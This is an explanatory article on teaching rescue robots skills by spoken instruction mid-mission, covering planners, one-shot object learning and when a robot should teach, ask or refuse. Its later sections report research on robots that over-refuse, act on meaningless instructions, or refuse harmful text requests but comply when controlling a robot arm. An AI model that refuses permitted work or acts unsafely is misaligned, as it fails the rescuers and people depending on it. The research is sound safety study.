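# Teaching robots new skills by natural-language instruction during a mission, and keeping that learning within limits

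## Why a rescue robot may have to learn during the mission

Teaching a robot by natural-language instruction means telling it, in ordinary speech or text, what an object is or how to do something, without reprogramming or retraining it. Suppose a robot is driving down the hallway of a damaged building to look for injured people. There may be some behind the closed doors on either side, but the robot only has a procedure for driving through an open doorway, not for opening a door. A person in radio contact knows that these doors open with a push. The robot can continue the search if it can understand this spoken instruction and act on it. Otherwise, it stays in the hallway or somebody takes over the controls.

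Describing what happens at that door requires some technical terms, which vary between authors. For example, some write "postcondition" instead of "effect".

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-fly learning | Acquiring new knowledge or a new skill while a task is under way and using it in that same task | The robot learns to push a door open and then searches the room behind it |
| One-shot learning | Learning something usable from a single example or a single description | After one sentence about what a medkit looks like, the robot can find one |
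| Instructor | The person who teaches the robot, whether or not that person also operates it | A firefighter explains the door over the radio while a colleague holds the controls |
| Open world | A setting in which objects, facts and possible actions turn up that nobody listed in advance | Nobody knows how many injured people the rooms hold |
| Grounding | Linking a word or symbol to something the robot can sense or do | "Red" corresponds to a certain output of the colour detector |
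| Skill | A stored procedure or trained controller that the robot can call on to bring about a result | "Drive through the doorway" |
| Precondition and effect | What must be true before an action can be used, and what the robot expects to be true after it | Before: the door is open. After: the robot is in the room |
| Planner | A program that searches for a sequence of known actions leading from the present state to a goal | Drive to the third door, go through it, look around |
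| Cognitive architecture | Software that joins perception, language, memory, planning and action in one system with readable knowledge | DIARC, from Tufts University |
| Vision-language-action model | A neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements | From a camera picture and "pick up the red box" it produces arm movements |
| Norm | An explicit rule saying what is forbidden, required or permitted in a given context | "Do not move debris while a person is under it" |
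| Safety filter | A component that checks each movement command just before execution and alters or blocks it if it would break a limit | It slows the arm when someone stands close |
| Teleoperation | Direct remote control of the robot by a person | A person steers with a game controller and watches the video |

### The planner at the closed door

*Task planning and explanation with virtual actions* (2022) works through nearly the same case. A robot is instructed to go from one room to another, but the door between them is closed. Its one relevant action, moving into a room, has three preconditions: the robot is in the first room, a door joins the two rooms, and that door is open. The effect is that the robot is in the second room. None of the planner's available actions opens a door, so it finds no plan and can't explain why. The paper adds a placeholder action whose precondition is a closed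 door and whose effect is an open one. The robot can't carry out this action, but a plan that contains it at least shows where the robot lacks an action it needs.

This is how a closed-world planner behaves. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) defines such a planner as one that is given a set of actions with their preconditions and effects, an initial state, and the goal conditions. It searches for a plan using only this information. An open-world planner must also handle unforeseen states of the world that block a solution which normally works. It must find another solution or, if none exists, report that.

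*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) explains why the obvious ways to adapt a closed-world planner fail in a rescue. The robot starts at the beginning of a long hallway with rooms off both sides, and a person who knows the building talks to it over a wireless audio link. Neither knows where the injured are. If the robot assumes that the world is closed and replans at every surprise, it replans constantly and often produces poor plans. It can't sense everything before planning either, because it doesn't know how many objects exist and so can't know when to stop looking. Preparing a branch of the plan for every contingency is impractical even when the possibilities are limited, and here even the number and types of objects are unknown.

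Talamadupula and colleagues instead let the commander describe opportunities: a door implies a room, a room may contain an injured person, and finding that person takes sensing, which costs time. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

net benefit = rewards of goals achieved − penalties for goals missed − costs of the actions used

The robot incurs an infinite penalty if it misses a mandatory goal, such as reaching the end of the hallway by a deadline. Reporting victims is a softer goal, so the robot can skip a room if a report wouldn't justify the search. This approach handles unknown objects well but helps less with the closed door. The planner accepts new objects, facts, goals and deadlines during a mission, but not new actions, so a robot that has no way to open a door gains little from knowing that somebody may be lying behind it.

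### Two assumptions about data

The usual way to teach a robot something new is data-driven learning, which trains a system on many examples, such as labelled images. Krause, Zillich and colleagues, in *Learning to Recognize Novel Objects in One Shot through Human-Robot Interactions* (2014), write that this approach assumes that training data is available and that the training is not urgent, and that neither is typically true in urban search and rescue.

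A rescue team may meet a container or an improvised barricade that appears in no image collection. Extra time wouldn't help much then, because there is little to train the robot on. In other cases the images exist, but gathering them, training the robot and checking the result takes longer than the mission allows. The time available depends on the disaster. According to Carnegie Mellon University's project page *Search and Rescue*, rescuers have about 48 hours to find people trapped in a collapsed structure, after which the chance of finding them alive is close to zero.

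Krause and colleagues argue this point without measuring it, and it is easy to overstate. Doors, stairs and people are very common in image collections, and a fire service can train its robots on door handles long before the next earthquake. The argument is strongest for situations that sensible preparation doesn't cover, which also arise outside rescue. Willmer (2018), in *Robots are being programmed to adapt in real time*, reports that Jean-Baptiste Mouret, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, points to the clean-up after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where robots kept breaking down or met hazards that stopped them. The manufacturer DEEP Robotics (2026) adds building fires, chemical leaks and flooded tunnels to the places that are hard to assess beforehand.

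For the remaining cases, Krause and colleagues propose one-shot learning from language, which they demonstrated by describing a medkit to a robot in a single sentence. They present it as a complement to data-driven learning. A description only helps if the robot can already recognise the parts it mentions, and the detectors for those parts are often trained on data. They also note that some things, such as plants and rock formations, are hard to describe because their irregular shapes rarely break down into parts that have names. The same is probably true of much of a collapsed building.

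### Why speech

An instructor could also type, draw on a screen or write a short program. In *Robots That Use Language*, a review of the field, Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) conclude that language works best as an interface when users are untrained, under high mental load, and busy with their hands and eyes. A rescuer can be all three at once. Keyboards and touch screens take practice, and their interfaces get more complicated as the behaviour to be commanded gets more complex, whereas people already use speech every day to direct others and ask for help.

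Steering a robot by remote control also distracts operators from their own surroundings, which may be dangerous, as Bonial, Foresta and colleagues (2023) note in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Grounded Human-Robot Communication*, a project of the US Army Research Lab and the University of Rochester. Speech might reduce this distraction, and the researchers expect it to cut training time and mental load. Their paper describes a working system and doesn't test that expectation on operators under stress.

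A joystick movement has one meaning, but a robot has to match a spoken instruction to objects and actions. This step is called grounding, and small changes of wording can make it fail. Bonial and colleagues compared two ways of analysing instructions to a simulated robot. The older method, based on the sentence's grammar, handled "Go to the left barrel" but failed on "Take a drive to the left barrel" because it looked for an action called "take". Their own method, based on the sentence's meaning, handled both. The comparison was informal and covered three instructions, but a person shouting into a radio is unlikely to choose words more carefully than an experimenter.

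### Learning by trial and error instead

A robot can also adapt without instruction. Mouret led ResiBots, a European research project on robots that recover from damage, and its best-known trials used a six-legged robot with one or more legs removed. The ResiBots machines tried other ways of moving until one worked, skipping the diagnosis that most robots attempt before responding to a fault.

Willmer puts the number of options open to a standard algorithm at roughly 10⁴⁷, so trying movements at random would take far too long. The team therefore gave the robot a "simulated childhood", in which an algorithm searched for useful ways of moving and stored about 13,000 of them before any damage occurred. After losing a leg, the robot picked from this collection and walked again within one to two minutes, generally after fewer than 10 attempts.

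A six-legged robot can learn to walk on five legs by trial and error fast enough for a rescue, and it needs neither a radio link nor a person who understands the fault. Hardly any instructor could describe in words how it should walk, so trial and error looks like the better method for this type of problem.

A failed step delays a walking robot by a few seconds, but a failed attempt to open a jammed door in an unstable building could bring something down. Mouret himself raised the concern that a robot learning by trial and error might harm the earthquake survivors it was meant to rescue. In the trials, somebody also had to carry the damaged robot back to its starting position, because it couldn't yet continue from where the damage happened. In 2018 he estimated that field use was at least four or five years away. A robot that is told what to do can skip much of the experimenting, but it then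 depends on the instruction being right.

### How rescuers use robots now

After two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon took snake robots to collapsed buildings in the coastal city of La Guaira. The jointed robots are about 1.2 metres long, with a camera at the front. A person steers the robot with a video-game controller while software coordinates the body segments, according to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*. At one building, search dogs had found no sign of survivors, but infrared cameras had indicated a possible survivor. Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026) reports that the robot went 4.5 to 6 metres into an opening, and the team could rule out that anyone, alive or dead, was there.

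The snake robots sent to Venezuela after the earthquakes found no survivors, but Piacente (2026), in *Robots serpiente apoyan las labores de búsqueda y rescate tras el terremoto en Venezuela*, credits them with clearing critical spots so that rescuers could redirect their efforts. The mission ran from 30 June to 3 July. It began six days after the earthquakes, although the team had packed and reached Miami within 24 hours of agreeing to go. In Mexico City in 2017, the same laboratory's robot entered a structure once during three days with a Red Cross team. Dogs and microphones remained the main search tools there, the team told IEEE Spectrum in *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*.

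In other uses, too, the robot goes in and people make the decisions. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles City Fire Department values its robots mainly for keeping crews out of danger, and the trade magazine files the article under remotely operated machines. At a joint rescue drill in Hangzhou on 27 November 2025, four-legged X30 robots from DEEP Robotics had to search for seven trapped people while sending three-dimensional maps and images to a command post, where staff decided where to send help. TecnoAndroid's *X30, il robot cane che entra dove l'uomo non può* says the test included having the robots find their own way, but doesn't say how many of the seven people they found.

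*Robot Dogs Are Now Carrying Fire Hoses and Scouting Disaster Zones*, from Tomorrow's World Today, reports the same manufacturer's strongest claim of independence, that its robots crossed a tunnel with no signal, using their own sensors and no outside help. A DEEP Robotics press release describes tunnel trials at a 2025 competition where relay robots helped its machines work through signal blind spots. If both accounts concern the same event, the robots may have had more of a link than the first account suggests. With or without a link, a robot that crosses a tunnel using skills it already has is not learning.

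The accounts from Venezuela don't mention any rescue robot failing because it didn't know something. They list equipment failures and problems with power supply, communications, transport and language, and Howie Choset, who heads the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, concluded that emergency robots must hold up under those conditions. This is weak evidence against the need for teaching, because under teleoperation the operator supplies the knowledge the robot lacks, and the gap only shows once the robot acts by itself. But it does mean that the case for teaching during a mission depends on robots more independent than most of those now in the field. It also depends on the radio link. A person with good video can simply steer the robot, and nobody can teach it without a signal, so instruction is most useful when the link can carry a sentence but not steady video.

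### Have pretrained models solved the data problem?

Krause and colleagues wrote in 2014, before large pretrained models, which learn from enormous collections of text and images before anyone puts them on a robot. Such a model can already name and recognize many ordinary objects, and the slow part of its training is finished before the mission begins. For everyday objects, both assumptions now hold far more often than they did then.

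Language models seem to reduce a robot's need to learn during a mission without removing it. *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023) describes a planner that queries a language model when it can't find a plan. The model supplies common-sense knowledge about what the robot's actions could achieve, and the planner adds these effects and tries again. However, the method assumes that somebody has already written down the robot's skills.

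*Being-0* (2025) shows the same limit on a humanoid robot. A vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, chooses the robot's next action from a library of skills. The model has presumably met thousands of descriptions of people opening doors, but the robot has no skill that would put this knowledge to use. The prompt therefore has to state that the robot cannot open doors and must go through open doorways. Vision-language-action models try to fill this gap by producing the movements themselves, though experiments are needed to show whether they can do so for a task outside their training.

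Disaster sites also often have little bandwidth, so Bonial and colleagues built their system to run without the internet. A robot in a basement with no signal cannot use a model hosted in a distant data centre.

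## Deciding whether to teach, ask back or refuse

An explanation can help the robot at the closed door only if the robot recognizes that it has no way to open the door. Someone then has to judge whether explaining is quicker than taking over the controls. Even a clear explanation may come from the wrong person or describe something dangerous, so the robot also needs grounds for asking back or refusing.

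### Noticing what is missing

A planner detects such a gap easily because its search ends without a plan. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) added self-assessment to the cognitive architecture DIARC. When someone asks whether the robot can reach a goal, the robot searches its database for an action with a matching effect, breaks that action into steps and checks that it can perform each one. If it finds no suitable action, it currently fails. The paper suggests asking another agent for help as a possible extension, and teaching would be one form of that help.

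The robot also estimates how likely it is to succeed. Each action has a success probability, which the system updates after every attempt. A newly learned action has no record yet, so the system multiplies the probabilities of its steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot reaches a door 95% of the time, finds the push plate 90% of the time and pushes the door open 80% of the time:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68

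Almost one attempt in three would fail, even though no single step fails more than one time in five. The multiplication also assumes that trouble with one step doesn't make trouble with the next more likely. That is doubtful in a damaged building, where the rubble that slows the robot on the way to the door may also block the door.

If the push is a new primitive action, one that DIARC doesn't break down further, the system assumes a success probability of 0.5, and the estimate for the whole task drops to 0.43. An instructor who hears this figure over the radio can't tell that it depends mainly on a default value, so the robot should probably add that it has never tried the step.

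Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the system by asking a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to dance. Before starting, the robot listed the steps of the dance and gave its chance of success as 0.9, a value the researchers had entered. When they paused it halfway through, it named the previous, current and next steps. After one successful dance, it put the probability at 0.91667. These figures fit a rule that treats the starting value as the success rate over five earlier attempts, since (5 × 0.9 + 1) / 6 = 0.91667. Under the same rule, a failure instead would have lowered the estimate to 0.75.

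The demonstration shows that the robot can report on itself, but it doesn't test whether its estimates are accurate. The researchers point out that the system's stored success probabilities don't account for the surroundings, although picking something up is harder in a cluttered room than in an open one. This is a serious gap for a rescue robot, because its success rate with intact doors is little help in predicting whether it can open a warped one. The researchers suggest having the robot rehearse the action many times in a physics simulation, which would require accurate models of the objects.

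### Robots that start without a task

A vision-language-action model doesn't search a list of actions, so it can't report that a search failed. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models hold still when they have no task they can carry out. The researchers ran six trained models in a simulated kitchen that allows ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each model started from the same 200 arrangements of objects, and only the instruction changed. The researchers counted a robot as not having started if its arm completed no task, touched nothing and stayed within 5 centimetres of its initial position.

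All six models moved in every episode when given an empty instruction. Five of them completed one of the kitchen tasks in 30.5 to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. All six also moved when the instruction was "Do something" or the meaningless string "xxx".

Two of the models also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". They started moving in all 400 episodes and completed some kitchen task in 61% and 73% of them. When given a valid instruction for a different task in the scene, the same models carried it out 92% and 96% of the time. The instruction therefore determined which task the robot did but did not affect whether it started. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which pair every instruction with a movement and include no cases where the robot should wait.

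They tried three remedies:

- **A written condition.** They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It stopped none of the six models.
- **A gate.** This program compares the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and holds the arm still if the two are nearly the same. It worked for five models, where it wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. For the sixth, it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through.
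- **Retraining with examples of holding still.** The retrained models no longer completed tasks on empty or meaningless input, though in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than 5 centimetres. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, they started every time.

An instruction about an absent object is probably the most likely of these errors in a rescue, where an instructor may refer to a door handle that has broken off. The study covers one simulated kitchen and no physical robot, so its rates won't apply directly to a hallway. Its results are still a good reason to have a separate component detect these errors, such as a planner that checks preconditions before the model is allowed to move anything.

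### When teaching saves time

Once the robot has reported that it can't open the door, the person can either teach it or steer it through. The following example uses invented numbers. Steering the robot through a door by teleoperation takes 4 minutes. Teaching takes 3 minutes once, after which the robot needs 1 minute per door and succeeds 70% of the time. When it fails, a person takes over and needs the usual 4 minutes. After the lesson, each door therefore takes on average:

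1 + 0.30 × 4 = 2.2 minutes

For 12 doors, teleoperation takes 48 minutes and teaching takes 3 + 12 × 2.2 = 29.4 minutes. Teaching takes less total time if there are at least two doors, or at least four if the success rate is 50%, the value DIARC uses for an untried primitive action.

| Doors | Teleoperation only | Teaching, 70% success | Teaching, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | 5.2 min | 6 min |
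| 2 | 8 min | 7.4 min | 9 min |
| 4 | 16 min | 11.8 min | 15 min |
| 12 | 48 min | 29.4 min | 39 min |

More generally, teaching saves time if

number of doors > teaching time / (success rate × teleoperation time − time per attempt)

In this example, teaching is never worthwhile at a success rate of 25% or less, because the attempts take at least as much time as they save.

Teaching also frees the person for other work. In the 12-door case with 70% success, the person spends about 17 minutes teaching and taking over, compared with 48 minutes steering the robot continuously. If the signal is too weak for video, the person can't open any doors by teleoperation, but a robot that has learned the push still opens about eight of the twelve.

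However, an average of 70% can cover two different situations. The doors may differ, so that the push works on most of them, or the explanation may be wrong for the whole building, for example because all its doors open towards the robot. In the second case, all 12 attempts fail and the search takes 3 + 12 × 5 = 63 minutes, 15 minutes longer than without teaching. If the instructor gives up after two failures, the search takes 53 minutes, so it is worth agreeing beforehand on how many failures end the experiment.

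So far, a failure has only wasted time. Suppose now that one failed push in 50, also an invented number, injures someone, perhaps because something falls on a person behind the door. The robot fails at 3.6 of the 12 doors on average, so the chance of at least one injury is about 7%. Whether that risk is acceptable for the 18.6 minutes that teaching saves depends on how urgently the people behind the doors need help and how often a human operator would cause the same accident.

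It seems better to sort the doors by risk first than to convert an injury into minutes and add it to the formula, which would hide the most important judgement in a single number. The robot can practise on doors where a failed push only wastes time, ideally with the instructor watching the first attempt, while a person decides separately about any door that may be holding up part of the wall.

### Conditions for accepting an instruction

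Even when teaching would save time, the robot shouldn't carry out every instruction it receives. Briggs and Scheutz's *Sorry, I Can't Do That* describes early work on a DIARC mechanism that rejects an instruction and explains why. According to Big Think's *Teaching Robots the Most Powerful Word in the English Language*, the robot accepts an instruction only if several conditions, known as felicity conditions, hold. The last two columns of the table apply these conditions to the door.

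| Condition | Question | Example of a problem | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do this? | It has no procedure for opening doors | Ask for an explanation |
| Ability | Is it physically able to? | The door is too heavy for its arm | Report this and suggest another robot |
| Timing and priority | Can it do this now, or is something else more urgent? | It is leading a survivor outside | Postpone the task |
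| Authority | May this person give the order? | A bystander gives it | Check with the commander |
| Permissibility | Would the action break a norm? | Someone is lying right behind the door | Refuse and explain |

Teaching helps only when the robot lacks knowledge. If the robot reports only that it can't open a door, the instructor may spend three minutes explaining how to push it when the real problem is that the robot's arm is too weak. The robot should therefore report which condition failed.

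The order of the checks also matters. If a robot asks for an explanation as soon as it lacks knowledge, it could learn an action and only then find that it must refuse to perform it. Checking authority and permissibility first avoids this in simple cases, but the robot can't always judge an action before it knows what the action involves. For example, "Secure the room" sounds harmless, but the explanation might include blocking the only exit. The robot should therefore check permissibility again after the lesson.

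It is hard to settle whose instructions a robot should follow in a rescue, where it may hear several people over one radio channel. The robot should react if an injured person shouts "stop", even though that person has no rank in the rescue team. A sensible rule might let only certain people start an action but allow anyone to interrupt it.

On permissibility, an article in The Conversation describes a robot with a general rule that it may refuse an instructed action that could cause harm. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind a chef to lift a knife and walk forward. Each command is harmless on its own, so the robot can recognize the danger only by considering the commands together with the chef's position. According to the article, the lab's programs are still far from handling such cases.

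IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that Briggs and Scheutz's robot ignores orders that would lead it to harm itself. This is reasonable for an expensive laboratory robot, but a rescue robot should accept a fairly high risk of damage to itself if a person might otherwise be hurt.

### Asking back without seeming to agree

A robot can't immediately accept or reject some instructions because it can't tell what they refer to. Untrained users in particular may leave such details out. Robots with a dialogue system typically ask which object the person means, but Jackson and Williams (2020) point out in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that they do so before checking whether the action is permissible. If a person tells a robot to punch "the student" and the robot asks whether that means Alice or Bob, it seems willing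 to punch one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it still seems willing to punch Bob.

In earlier studies, the same researchers found that people who watched such an exchange believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and also judged the act itself to be more permissible.

Jackson and Williams therefore changed the order. For every possible meaning of the instruction, the robot makes a temporary copy of its knowledge about the world and simulates the action there. It then sorts the meanings into those it can and may carry out and those it can't or mustn't. What it says next depends on how many acceptable meanings remain:

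- If there are none, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
- If there is one, it says that it assumes this meaning and starts.
- If there are several, it asks the person to choose among these only.

In one demonstration, the robot isn't allowed to fetch a fragile vase. When a person says "Get the vase", it replies that it assumes they mean the plastic one and that fetching the fragile one is forbidden, then sets off.

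The researchers tested the method with 80 participants in the United States, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office asks a robot to steal the cash box for him. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green or the red box. In the other, it explains that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the second video found the robot more intelligent and its answer more appropriate, and thought it less likely to consider the theft permissible.

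They also considered the theft less permissible themselves. The Bayes factor for this last result was 18.7, meaning the data were 18.7 times as likely if the new method lowers these ratings as they were if it makes no difference. The evidence for the other results was much stronger, with factors of about 800 to 13,000. But the participants judged a single scripted scene online, and none of them had given the robot the order themselves.

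In a rescue, the method is riskiest when only one acceptable meaning remains, because the robot may have overlooked the object the person meant and then acts on the wrong one. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot has already checked that the action is permissible, but they suggest asking for confirmation where a wrong assumption could have very serious consequences. If the instruction is to pull away a beam and the robot can see only one of the two beams there, it should wait for confirmation.

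The method also struggles with an instruction like "Take the thing to the place", which may have hundreds of meanings. The robot can't simulate them all in a reasonable time, and people wouldn't want to hear them all. The researchers suggest that the robot instead mention two or three likely meanings or say which words were unclear.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Jackson and Williams let the robot treat each meaning as either acceptable or unacceptable, but often it can't be sure. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proposes a way to decide under this uncertainty. CATWAY is a gate between the person's instruction and the robot's skills. It estimates how likely the instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. An order from someone without the authority to give it counts as unsafe. The robot should execute a clear instruction, ask about an ambiguous one and refuse the other two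 kinds. Every other combination has a price, and so does asking about an instruction that needed no question:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Derner chose these prices to express priorities, and an operator can change them. For each response, the gate multiplies the prices by the estimated probabilities, adds up the results and picks the cheapest response. Suppose an instruction is 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be unsafe:

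- Execute: 0.06 × 20 = 1.20
- Ask: 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06
- Refuse: 0.94 × 4 = 3.76

The robot asks, but if the risk falls to 5%, the penalty is 1.00 for executing and 1.05 for asking, so it executes. When an instruction can only be either clear or unsafe, the robot refuses outright only if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 60%.

To estimate the probabilities, a language model classifies the instruction ten times, then rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk in one further answer. A statistical model that Derner fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these 11 answers. The ratings are necessary because the ten classifications usually agree with each other. With two of the six language-model configurations, a gate that used only the classifications asked about every clear instruction instead of executing it.

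Derner then tested the gate on other household instructions, on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and on a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. He compared the gate with simply prompting the same language model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse".

| Average price per instruction | CATWAY | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Factory arm and delivery robot | 0.05 | 0.31 |
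| Smart home | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six configurations, even after a scripted person had insisted on the order. The simple prompt was almost as safe in its first decisions, letting through only one of 852. Most of CATWAY's advantage must therefore come from handling the other instructions better, although it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt.

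A prompt that included the price table was a stronger competitor. Outside the household set, CATWAY's decisions had a significantly lower price than this prompt's in only two of the six configurations. CATWAY also needs 11 model answers per decision instead of one, which could cause a noticeable delay on a robot with a small onboard computer.

The main limitation is that CATWAY has only made decisions about text and has never controlled a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that seven language models refused 73% of potentially harmful requests in text but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. In 612 trials on a physical robot in which six of these models directed the gripper's position, they refused 18% of the time.

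### How much refusing is too much?

A robot can avoid carrying out any unsafe instruction by refusing everything, so a test has to count refusals as well as accidents. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulation for this purpose, called EED Gym, in *When Robots Say No*. The robot receives safe and risky commands along with an imprecise estimate of the risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. Asking for clarification makes the risk estimate more precise.

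The researchers trained four versions of the robot by reinforcement learning, rewarding task progress and penalising accidents, and compared them with simple rules. "Unsafe compliance" is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then led to an accident. In the stress test, the robot faced unfamiliar types of users and conditions such as less reliable risk estimates.

| Robot | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode |
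|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 70.2% | 0 |
| Refuses above a fixed risk estimate | 25.8% | 10.6 |
| Four trained versions, normal conditions | 1.3–1.9% | 14.2–16.9 |
| Four trained versions, stress test | 8.3–11.4% | 25.5–31.2 |

Under stress, the trained robots refused almost twice as often, but their rate of unsafe compliance was about six times as high. Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a robot safer, because it may refuse the wrong commands. According to the paper's abstract, blocking high-risk actions in advance eliminates unsafe compliance, but the version that does this still had rates of 1.3% and 8.3%.

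When the researchers tested a version of the robot that could not ask for clarification or propose alternatives, unsafe compliance rose from 1.7% to 5.0% under normal conditions, while the number of refusals hardly changed. This version was also much worse at telling justified refusals from unjustified ones.

In EED Gym, the rule with a fixed risk limit refused 10.6 times per episode, and 91% of these refusals were justified, so about one was wrong. A trained robot in the same comparison refused 19.2 times per episode, with 78% justified, so about four were wrong. In return, unsafe compliance fell from 25.8% to 0.5%.

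Kuzmenko and Shvai showed 54 participants, most of them young adults in Ukraine, written scenes in which someone gives a robot a dangerous order. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in a robot that obeyed at 2.84. A refusal that expressed concern for people scored 6.11, and one that offered a safer alternative scored 6.20. Derner, however, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. The two results are compatible, because every order in the 54-person study was clearly risky. That study shows that people appreciate a justified refusal, but it didn't test how they react to an unjustified one.

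### Wrongful refusal in an emergency

A rescue robot that wrongly refuses to enter a room may leave somebody trapped there, which is more serious than the annoyance a household robot causes by wrongly refusing to fetch a cup. A rule that permits refusal whenever harm is possible is therefore too broad for rescue work, because almost any movement in a collapsed building could cause harm. The robot has to compare the danger of acting with the danger of doing nothing.

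Derner's penalty table leaves out part of this comparison because it assigns no penalty to refusing an unsafe instruction. That makes sense in a kitchen, but in a rescue, moving a concrete slab can be unsafe and still be the only way to reach someone in time. A rescue team would have to assign a penalty to that refusal too, or leave such decisions to the commander.

As long as the radio works, asking when in doubt takes little time. If the robot hesitates over 28% of clear instructions, as CATWAY did with household ones, and always asks instead of refusing, it will ask about three unnecessary questions at 12 doors. At 20 seconds each, these add one minute to the search, compared with the 18.6 minutes that teaching saved in the example above. The questions also take up the attention of a person who may be busy, so they should be short and suggest an answer.

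Without a radio link, the robot can only execute or refuse an instruction. With Derner's penalties, it then executes if the probability that the instruction is unsafe is below about 17%, compared with about 5% when it can ask. The robot therefore takes considerably more risk just when nobody can correct it. Derner also tried doubling the penalty for refusing a clear instruction, which seems natural in an emergency. A robot that can't ask would then accept a risk of up to 29%.

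A single table of penalties for wrong decisions is a poor fit for a whole rescue mission. Driving a few metres into a room to look around is usually easy to reverse, and wrongly refusing could leave a victim undiscovered, so the robot should rarely refuse such instructions. Pulling on a beam that may be holding up the ceiling can't be undone. If the robot has no signal, it should leave the beam alone, mark the place and return to where it can ask.

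## Teaching objects and actions by describing them

Once a robot has accepted a lesson, it can translate the instructor's sentence into a logical structure, a short list of statements such as "X is a box" and "X is white". Each statement refers to something the robot can already detect or do, so its vision system or planner can use the list without any training. A person can also read the list to check what the robot has understood. The cognitive architecture DIARC handles both objects and actions this way.

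### A medkit on a table

Krause and colleagues placed a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, in front of a table with several objects unfamiliar to it. The instructor asked the robot whether it could see a medkit. DIARC treats this question as an order to look for one, because the robot has to look before it can answer. The robot's "find" action sent the object type "medkit" to the vision system. The vision system had no definition of this type and couldn't start a search, so the robot asked what a medkit looks like.

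"It is a white box with a red cross on it," the instructor replied. Because the robot had just asked, it took this sentence as an explanation of the word "medkit". It translated the sentence into five statements about two unknown things, X and Y, and the vision system grouped them into three searches:

| Statements | What the vision system looks for |
|---|---|
| color(X, white) and type(X, box) | White boxes |
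| color(Y, red) and type(Y, cross) | Red crosses |
| on(Y, X) | A cross that is on one of the boxes |

The vision system builds each search from existing modules by matching the statements with each module's logical description of what it can recognise. One module divides the camera image into candidate objects. Others check each candidate's colour, shape or surface pattern, and any candidate that fails a check drops out. A last module follows the remaining object from image to image.

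"Red cross" could mean a solid cross-shaped object or a pattern printed on something else. The robot only had a module for cross patterns, so it searched the surfaces of the objects on the table. With modules for both, it would have had to consider both meanings.

After this one sentence, the robot confirmed that it saw a medkit. When the medkit was in a different place and pose, the robot still recognised it and pointed to it. The description helps because it names the parts and how they fit together, which stay the same when the box turns.

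Krause and colleagues taught the robot two more objects in the same way, a yellow box with a radioactivity symbol and an orange cylinder with a biohazard symbol. Three objects are a small sample, and the researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept without giving a success rate. They write that it isn't clear how many objects a convincing test would need.

### Choosing the description

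The robot takes the instructor's words literally. The instructor didn't mention a colour for the radioactivity and biohazard symbols, so the robot would accept them in any colour. The instructor defined the medkit as having a red cross, so the robot would ignore a green first-aid box with a white cross, even though a rescue team would want to know about it. "A box with a cross on it" would cover both boxes, but also a crate with a cross painted on it.

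A longer description excludes more of these lookalikes, but it also makes the robot more likely to miss the real object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets each check right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. With five checks, it recognises a medkit 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the instructor adds that there is a handle on top, the robot needs two more checks, and the rate falls to 70% (0.95⁷). In a collapsed building, dust may also turn the white box grey, and it will then fail the colour check even if the module works perfectly. An instructor should probably mention only the features likely to have survived.

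Because the robot must already recognise every part of a description, irregular things such as plants are hard to teach this way. Krause and colleagues suggest training the robot on images of them in advance and then using their names in descriptions. A flower bed could then be described as several flowers in a row. A fire service could likewise train the robot on images of rubble, and an instructor could later describe a blocked exit as a door with rubble in front of it.

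Another limitation is that the researchers left out phrases that only help to locate an object, because distinguishing them from phrases that define the object takes a lot of background knowledge. In "the white box on the top shelf", for example, "on the top shelf" helps the robot find the medkit but isn't part of what a medkit is. A rescuer in a hurry would probably include the shelf, and the robot might then conclude that a box on the floor can't be a medkit.

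In principle, the robot doesn't need to see the object during the lesson. If the description is unambiguous and the robot knows every part it mentions, the instructor can describe the object before the robot enters the building. Krause and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't demonstrate it.

### One sentence about a closed door

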